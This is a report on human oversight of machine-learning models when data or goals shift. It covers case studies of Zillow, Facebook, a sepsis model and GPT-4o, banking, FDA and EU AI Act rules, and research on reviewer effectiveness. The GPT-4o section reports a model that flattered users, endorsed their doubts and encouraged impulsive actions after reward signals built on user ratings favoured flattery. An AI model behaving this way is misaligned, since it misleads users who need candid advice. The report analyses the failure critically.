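Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 data analysts and managers for *Fits and Starts* (2021), starting with people they already knew or who had taken part in earlier studies. Only eight actively used AutoML. Ten were experimenting with it and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it, so many of their worries were about what might happen. The main worry was that easier tools would let people make bad decisions faster. One participant compared giving AutoML to untrained colleagues with "giving a loaded gun to a child" and wanted to restrict it to data scientists. Others thought a rough answer would do for many business questions, or valued the tools because they exposed bad data early.

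*How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021), a survey at one multinational IT company, reports the same preference for partial automation. Averaged across ten stages of work, from gathering requirements to making decisions with the model, the most popular choice, at 42%, was a system that makes suggestions while a person directs the work. Full automation was the choice of 14%. Respondents wanted the most automation in building and releasing models. In every role, from data scientist to domain expert, they wanted gathering requirements to stay fairly manual.

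That result comes from a narrow group, recruited through the company's internal chat channels and through the researchers' own colleagues and friends. Of 217 qualified participants, only 75 finished the survey. Wang and colleagues also suggest a less principled reason for the preference, that people in 2020 may have found it hard to imagine how software could gather requirements at all.

AI agents have since weakened several of these reasons for manual work. The agent at Meta kept the changes that helped, which addresses the complaint that tools start every search from scratch. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed liked to choose experiments themselves partly because they could not keep track of many at once, which is easier for an agent. Agents can also write the code that connects tools, which took up much of AutoML users' time. Agents are less dependable at maintenance, as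 the MLOps-Bench results showed, so people still have good reason to check their work.

The worry about untrained users has probably grown, because an agent makes it even easier to build a model without understanding the data. An agent might have explained the model's design more clearly to the participant who would not sign it off, but somebody at the company would still have had to answer for its mistakes.

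Agents have changed the choice of goal less than any other part of maintaining models. One participant in Xin and colleagues' study, the technology chief of a small company that automated document processing, found that business colleagues' ideas of accuracy were quite different from the usual statistical measures. One person might count a document as correct if most of its fields were right, and another only if the invoice total was right. The technology chief had to talk to many people about what accuracy meant and how they wanted to report it. An agent could now collect all their definitions and calculate the score under each, but people would still have to agree on which one the company should use.

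## Case reports: four systems whose conditions or objectives changed

Interviews with engineers reveal little about what the managers above them decide. Some of those decisions have become public after failures, through lawsuits, leaked documents and companies' own explanations. These sources need careful reading, because investors who sue want damages and companies explaining a mistake want to protect their reputations.

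### Zillow Offers

Zillow publishes estimates of home values that influence what sellers ask. In 2018 it also began buying homes through a new business, Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to owners, did light repairs and tried to resell quickly. On a call with analysts, Zillow (2021) said it had wanted to earn money from handling sales, without betting on prices. It aimed to keep its average margin per home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. This required its models to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later.

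At first, Zillow had people check its software's prices. Local agents came up with a figure to compare with the software's, and property experts at the Seattle headquarters vetted the offers, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in November 2021. Under Rich Barton, who became chief executive in February 2019, the company cut back both checks so that offers would go out faster. Barton's target was 5,000 homes a month. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told Lambert (2022, *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*) that buying and selling homes is profitable only on a massive scale, which requires a lot of automation.

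Early in 2021 home prices rose faster than the models had forecast. Zillow's offers were too low to attract enough sellers, but the homes it did resell made unusually large profits. In the second quarter the average margin was 5.76%, nearly three times the upper limit Zillow had set. A margin that high meant the forecasts were off, and Wacksman acknowledged that much of it came from rising prices. Management still took the results as a reason to expand. The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* quotes the finance chief, Allen Parker, telling analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace." Parker also said that the models were not keeping up with prices at the time.

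In June Zillow upgraded its published estimate to react faster to the market. According to Businessweek, it also "turned up the dials" on its offers. Investors who later sued the company allege that managers did this through a programme called Project Ketchup, adding an average of 4% to 8% to offers between about June and August, on top of the prices indicated by the algorithm and by Zillow's pricing analysts. Their claims appear in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). On a $350,000 home, the increase would be $14,000 to $28,000. If the upgraded estimate was already catching up with the market, managers may have corrected the same error a second time.

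Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Then price growth slowed. Contractors could not renovate the homes fast enough, and the median time Zillow held a home before selling it rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Lambert describes a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, asked $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% before costs.

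On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Barton told analysts that the company had been unable to predict home prices accurately, erring both high and low, through a pandemic, a frozen market and then a boom. Businessweek's sources, who included current and former employees and competitors, blamed the way Zillow had used its software.

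The figures are consistent with both accounts. The average margin fell from 5.76% in the second quarter to between −5% and −7% in Zillow's forecast for the fourth, a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. The alleged increase of 4 to 8 points in purchase prices would explain roughly a third to three quarters of that drop, and slower price growth and higher costs would explain the rest. However, the second-quarter margin was unusually high because of the earlier forecasting error. Zillow had planned to break even, and the alleged increase is about as large as the entire forecast loss.

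Other evidence supports the insiders' account. Redfin, a competitor, had begun making more cautious offers in March, so the risk was visible to at least one company in the same market. Parker's remark also shows that management chose to grow knowing the models were lagging. But the size of the increases is still only alleged. A second order by the same court, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), describes them as up to 7%, which does not quite match the earlier figure. The trial is due to begin in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

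Sellers' choices may also have made the forecasting errors more expensive. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a company whose model is right on average across all homes can still overpay for the homes it buys. Testing the model on past sales would not reveal this, because those owners were not choosing whether to accept the model's offers.

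Zillow could have retrained its models and continued. Barton told analysts that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But the business needed to be at least ten times larger to succeed, and at that size another error could put the whole company at risk. More accurate forecasts would have reduced that risk, but someone would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

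### Facebook's ranking weights

Facebook's managers wrote their new priority into the formula that ranked posts, rather than adding it on top of a model's output as Zillow's had. In late 2017, users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The company decided to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent on the platform and undervaluing interactions between people.

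This changed the objective, and staff had little more than a month to turn the new one into point values. Metz describes the resulting scoring system in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), drawing on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. The company could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

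Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes would get 100 points. A post with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long comments would get 10 + 50 + 150 = 210, even if every comment was an insult.

To choose the points, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The points therefore partly measured what would make people post more, which was the company's original concern but is a poor proxy for meaning. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the surveys did not seem to ask about the content of posts or comments.

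According to an internal note, the new ranking improved the usual measures during 2018, increasing interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the News Feed. There were exceptions, such as a fall in daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was using a different mix with more video in 11 countries.

Other internal research found problems that these measures missed. A November 2018 memo reported that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and warned that publishers could profit from this. An April 2019 note relayed complaints from European political parties that the new ranking favoured provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own campaigning, but similar complaints came from several countries.

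Facebook's data scientists also found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation or toxic content. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how the company changed the weights, starting before the new ranking took effect.

| Period | Angry reaction | Love and sad reactions |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
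| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the weights of several reactions. The company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". But giving every emotion the same weight was also a decision about what to promote. When staff settled on a weight of zero for anger in 2020, they asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

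After the company cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and its data scientists found no change in users' activity. These results are better evidence about the weight than the parties' complaints, although Merrill and Oremus do not describe how the data scientists separated its effect from that of other changes made at the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments.

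The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the original formula. It argued that a reaction people use less often than a like is a stronger signal of interest, and noted that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Merrill and Oremus give weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry reactions. At five points per reaction, angry reactions would account for less than 2% of the points from these three sources. The weight given to angry reactions therefore cannot have reshaped the average feed by itself, but it could still matter for posts that attracted a lot of anger. Angry comments also earned far more points than angry emojis.

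A flaw in the formula also weakened the company's safeguards. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. A few reached a billion, and a post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even if Facebook halved it.

The formula gave points for comments regardless of their tone, so more accurate predictions would not have stopped the software from promoting posts that attracted angry comments.

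### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Facebook removed the anger reaction from its formula fourteen months after it first proposed cutting the reaction weights. In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped its sepsis alerts within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment helps. The hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, that scored patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. In April 2020, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in their 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". In this example of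 concept drift, a fever that had once pointed to a bacterial infection might now come from the virus. One of the letter's authors chairs the committee, so the letter is partly an account of the committee's own decision.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it.

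| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. That would raise the share of patients with alerts with no change in how the model worked. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, well short of 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from a change in those already there.

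Those extra alerts were not necessarily wrong, since more than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues' figures confirm that the nurses were right about the number of alerts. They do not show how much less informative each alert had become, because the study did not measure the model's accuracy.

The model may also have performed poorly from the start. A Michigan study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Those records predate the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot explain the result, though it may have made an existing problem impossible to ignore.

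The consequences of errors also changed. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. If a nurse already has too many patients, every unnecessary alert takes time from someone who needs care, which calls for a higher decision threshold. An accurate alert could also prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis.

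The committee could have raised the threshold or waited for enough data to retrain, but switching the model off was quicker. Neither paper reports whether patients did better or worse without the alerts, so the evidence that the committee should have the right to act is stronger than the evidence that it made the right decision.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and that a committee monitor the model and tell clinicians how it has acted on their reports. Some of the changes they list would be hard to see in the data alone. For example, doctors recorded sepsis more often when hospitals received different payments for it than for other conditions. A model retrained on those records could learn the effect of the payment rules as if it were a change in patients' health.

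### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI calls this sycophancy, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People choose the signals and how much each counts. For this update, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

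A simple example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer wins when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

which means when w is below 1/3. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers candour and nobody has asked for flattery.

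OpenAI's standard tests before release generally gave good results, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The company judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to get good ratings through flattery would also do well in the trial, so the trial was a weak check for sycophancy.

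Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

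OpenAI published two explanations within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, published on 2 May, mentions the testers' doubts, which the first omits. In it, OpenAI also committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. A better measure of satisfaction might have reduced the flattery, but only the later commitments would give testers' doubts more influence over a release.

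Fortune (2025) reported a competing explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. He compared what he said were the system prompts from before and after the reversal, and suggested that changes in their wording could have caused the flattery. OpenAI's Sunday fix shows that a prompt can reduce the behaviour, but it does not establish that the earlier prompt caused it. The prompt and the training changes could both have contributed. OpenAI called its account of the training changes an early assessment.

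People had also begun to use ChatGPT differently. OpenAI wrote that many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery that is merely annoying in a reply about a recipe can be dangerous in one about stopping a medicine. A bad answer could therefore do more harm than before, but the release tests did not yet account for the new uses or the greater risk.

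### Who noticed and who could act

People helped cause three of these failures. Zillow's management raised offers while the forecasts lagged, Facebook's staff set the weights, and OpenAI's staff added the new signal and approved the release. The pandemic was the main cause of the Michigan failure. People also ended all four failures, so the number of people involved explains little compared with what they knew and had the power to do.

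The Michigan nurses, Facebook's data scientists and OpenAI's testers all noticed something that the main measures missed. The nurses' reports led a committee with authority over the model to switch it off. Facebook's staff could propose new weights, but the company rejected their proposals twice in 2019 and did not cut the weights again until 2020. OpenAI's testers could express doubts but had no veto. At Zillow, the people best placed to question an individual price had lost much of their role before the company raised its offers.

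Retraining on newer sales might have improved Zillow's forecasts, and retraining on records of COVID-19 patients might eventually have improved the sepsis scores. At Facebook and OpenAI, retraining on fresh data with the same weights in the objective would probably have reinforced the problem, because the software was already learning to produce what those weights rewarded.

The four organisations also differed in how easily they could undo a mistake. OpenAI could return to an earlier version, and the hospital could rely on its staff again. Zillow could stop making offers, but it still owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200 (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). When a model's decisions are hard to reverse, checking each one beforehand is more useful than being able to roll the model back quickly.

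These patterns are plausible, but four cases cannot establish them, especially since these cases became well known because something went wrong. Newspapers rarely investigate a manager who correctly overrides a pricing model or a committee that leaves a working model alone, so these cases cannot show how often human intervention helps.

The same problem affects the lesson OpenAI drew about its testers. If testers had doubts about half of all updates, and one update in ten was bad and always raised doubts, a veto would stop four good updates for every bad one. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had doubts about updates that worked well, so we cannot tell from its account whether a veto would have been a good general rule or only the right decision in this case.

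Each case also lacks a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Zillow might have lost money even if it had not raised its offers, and its agents might have shared the market's optimism if management had kept them. If the offers exceeded the pricing analysts' figures, as the investors claim, the analysts were probably more cautious, but they were not necessarily right. To find out how well people catch a model's errors, researchers have to give reviewers cases with known answers.

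## Official rules on human responsibility, and tests of whether human review works

Regulators in the United States and Europe expect people to oversee models in banking, medicine and other fields where errors can do serious harm. Their rules cover new data and new versions of a model in some detail, but are less consistent about changes in what an organisation wants from the model. A churn model would normally fall outside the three sets of rules below, but a lender's credit model or a hospital's alarm software could fall under at least one.

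### Banks: a statement of purpose and independent challenge

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on models that large banks had used since 2011. Its successor is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They recommend that development begin with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. The statement also helps whoever inherits the model. If the file records that a bank built its credit model to predict defaults within a year so that it could turn down loans that would lose money, a successor can ask whether the bank still has that goal.

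Under SR 26-2, banks should check not only the data but also whether a model still performs as expected as products, activities, clients and market conditions change. The bank makes some of these changes itself, so its staff can know about them before any detector could flag them. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank may correct the output by hand (an "overlay"), adjust the model or rebuild it.

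The guidance comes closest to a rule on changed objectives where it discusses new uses. A sound model with accurate outputs can still carry a high risk if a bank misapplies it. Suppose a bank starts using a model that accurately predicts defaults to choose which customers get a higher credit limit. The safest customers may be people who never borrow, so accuracy at predicting defaults is little help with this choice. The regulators recommend further analysis and a review of existing controls before a bank extends a model's use in this way.

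SR 26-2 is less clear about what should happen when a bank's priorities change but its use of the model does not. A bank that has become more averse to losses may keep using the same model for the same loans and change only the cost it assigns to a default. The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, relative to the model's objectives and business use, but this will reveal a mismatch with the new priorities only if someone has already updated the objectives. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation. Read literally, a bank that calculates its decision threshold in a spreadsheet could change the costs there without changing anything the guidance calls a model. The safer reading is that the threshold is part of the model's use, which the guidance does cover.

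The most demanding idea in the document is "effective challenge", a critical analysis by experts who are independent of the people they are checking. These experts need technical knowledge and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Standing matters because experts can see that something is wrong and still be unable to make their company act on it, as happened to Facebook's data scientists and OpenAI's testers. An expert in credit models may still be a poor judge of how much risk the bank should take, which is a question for its management.

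The guidance is not itself enforceable. The regulators write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. SR 11-7 recommended reviewing every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets each bank decide how often to review. This saves work on less important models, but it also removes a regular review at which someone might have noticed that a model's purpose was out of date.

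SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide how to control them through its general risk management. If a bank used an agent like Meta's to rewrite its credit model, the guidance would cover the credit model but not the agent. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced that the OCC and the other two regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

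### Medical devices: updates approved in advance

The maker of a medical device in the United States generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with retraining could therefore need repeated applications. Under a law of December 2022, the maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the change must be consistent with the plan and the device must remain safe and effective.

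The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends a plan in three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe in detail. Take software that monitors hospital patients and raises an alarm when one of them deteriorates:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the model to reduce false alarms.
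- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will do it. It covers the data, the events that trigger retraining, the parts of the model that may change, the tests and the results needed to pass them, and the procedure for releasing, monitoring and rolling back an update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

In a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff said that the impact assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. This gives some protection against a series of updates that each make a model slightly worse.

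Software may carry out some updates by itself. The plan has to state which changes will be automatic and which need a person's review, and FDA staff suggested that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the earlier version of the guidance, says the maker should then describe the local conditions that justify a local change.

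The statute bars a plan from including a change of intended use, so the FDA could not waive that limit. A plan should also generally keep to the device's existing indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because the FDA thinks most changes to them would be hard to assess in advance. Exceptions include naming an additional compatible device. The FDA's guidance gives example scenarios to show which changes would be suitable for a plan.

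| Device | Change that fits an authorised plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict something new |
| Skin-lesion tool | Use on more smartphones that meet a minimum camera specification | Adding thermal images, or giving the tool to patients |
| Cancer-imaging system | Faster detection with no loss of accuracy | Use with a different dose of the imaging drug |

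A new target will often mean a new claim about what the device does, so the maker and the FDA both have to reassess it. But how serious each kind of error is considered can change while the intended use stays the same. In the cancer-imaging scenario, retraining made the software 20% faster, and the plan allowed this on condition that sensitivity and specificity did not fall below a set level. The maker had decided in advance not to accept more missed cancers or false alarms in exchange for speed. If doctors later wanted to miss fewer cancers and would accept more false alarms in return, retraining for that purpose would break the condition on specificity, and the maker would probably need a new authorisation.

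The plan therefore fixes certain preferences along with the technical methods. This protects patients from a company that quietly lowers its standards. It helps less in an emergency like the spring of 2020, when crowded hospitals had good reason to tolerate fewer alarms, unless the maker foresaw such a situation and wrote it into the plan.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. These duties fall on makers, so a hospital that later wants its alarm software to do something different has no plan to amend, though it should receive an explanation of each update the maker releases.

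Other countries may adopt similar rules. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed a set of principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in August 2026.

### The European Union: people with the power to stop a system

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers many fields. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring software, hiring software and AI in certain regulated products. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

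Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime.

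Most of these powers suit the customer-service worker in the earlier example. Monitoring under Article 72 produces information that a product manager would need. Neither article requires anyone to ask whether the system should keep the same goal. A loan officer with full authority under Article 26 can overrule a credit score, but she cannot decide that the bank should predict something other than default.

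The Act deals with a changed purpose mainly through its rules on assessment. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

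This resembles the FDA's scheme, but the Act does not expressly ban planning a change of purpose. The exemption in Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system "and its performance", so it would be a weak basis for such a plan. A provider that wanted approval for two purposes would do better to have both assessed at the start.

A deployer can also change the purpose of a system it has bought. Suppose a firm buys software that predicts which customers will leave, and uses it to predict which job applicants would soon resign. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under Article 25 the firm takes on the duties of a provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original provider to give such a firm technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails, and allow access for testing. The original provider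 does not have these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its software into a high-risk system. People who give a model a new purpose may not know what its developers left out, a common problem that these duties would help with.

The amendment also postponed the main duties. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43(4) and 72 are outside the postponed part of the Act, but they will have little practical effect before those dates because they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the same dates. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template.

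If a type of system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could discourage repairs to outdated models. A lender that redesigned an old credit model to correct an outdated target would take on the full set of duties, but it might stay exempt if it left the model alone while its borrowers changed. The amendment does not define a significant change in design, so it is uncertain whether ordinary retraining would count.

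Two smaller changes affect the people who oversee AI systems. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems is unchanged. Deployers may now also use sensitive data, such as records of ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Obermeyer and colleagues needed data on race to discover that a care algorithm favoured White patients. The new rule allows such checks under strict conditions but does not require them.

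### When a reviewer makes things worse

All three sets of rules assume that suitable people with enough authority will notice when a model is wrong. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from various countries and challenged this assumption. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency may get permission to use a faulty algorithm by promising that a person will check its output, and the person who fails to catch an error takes the blame.

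Simple arithmetic shows how review can fail even when the reviewer is conscientious. Suppose a model makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors, but she also overrules 10% of the 900 correct decisions. There are now 50 + 90 = 140 errors. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct decisions overruled × (1 − error rate)

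Here the left side is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the same reviewer checked a model that was wrong 30% of the time, the two sides would be 0.15 and 0.07, and she would cut the errors from 300 to 220. As models improve, a reviewer has to be more selective to reduce errors.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It tended to do better than people alone when they were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what most reviewers of predictions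 do.

People may still contribute something to these combinations, which did better on average than people working without AI. A hospital that compares its doctors' results before and after buying a system may therefore see an improvement even if the system would do better without the doctors. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has become much stronger since. If the pattern still holds, a reviewer who makes ordinary decisions alongside a current model is more likely to lower its accuracy than these averages suggest.

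Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of oversight, because the reviewer's purpose may be to prevent a few very costly mistakes. In the loan example, suppose each error the reviewer causes costs one unit and each error she catches would have cost five. She then saves 5 × 50 = 250 units and adds 90 in new costs, so the bank should keep her even though she increases the number of errors. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on the cost the bank assigns to each kind of error.

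### Reviewers who know something the model does not

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. A model gives each case a risk score based on county records. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), worked out what the scores should have been and compared staff decisions on cases with correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

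The staff had an advantage over the model because they had heard what the caller reported, while the model used only administrative records. A reviewer who looks at the same data as the model, in less detail, has less chance of spotting its errors. The staff were also professionals handling real cases, so this is stronger evidence about oversight in practice than an experiment with volunteers.

The study has limits as a test of oversight. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, whether or not it was a wrong judgement about the child. Overruling a score also protects one family but doesn't fix the software. Finally, the model used removal from home by the authorities within two years as a proxy for danger to the child, and staff could not change that proxy.

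Later work suggests that training does not fully protect people against the automation bias that Article 14 warns about. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases and a language model's suggestions to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors' diagnoses scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half, who saw suggestions without errors. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than trust in bad advice.

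Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to help find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in which doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes should have them work without it occasionally.

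A second reviewer helps only if the two do not make the same mistakes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches and their errors are independent, a quarter get through. If both are fooled by the same resemblance or trust the software too much, up to half could get through.

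### What the tests leave out

These studies all concern individual predictions or diagnoses, so they are relevant to the loan officer, the customer-service worker, and the AI Act's provisions on overriding an output. They are less relevant to a product manager who approves new versions, because she sees test results for thousands of cases. Her mistakes are more likely to come from a poor choice of test than from trusting a particular score.

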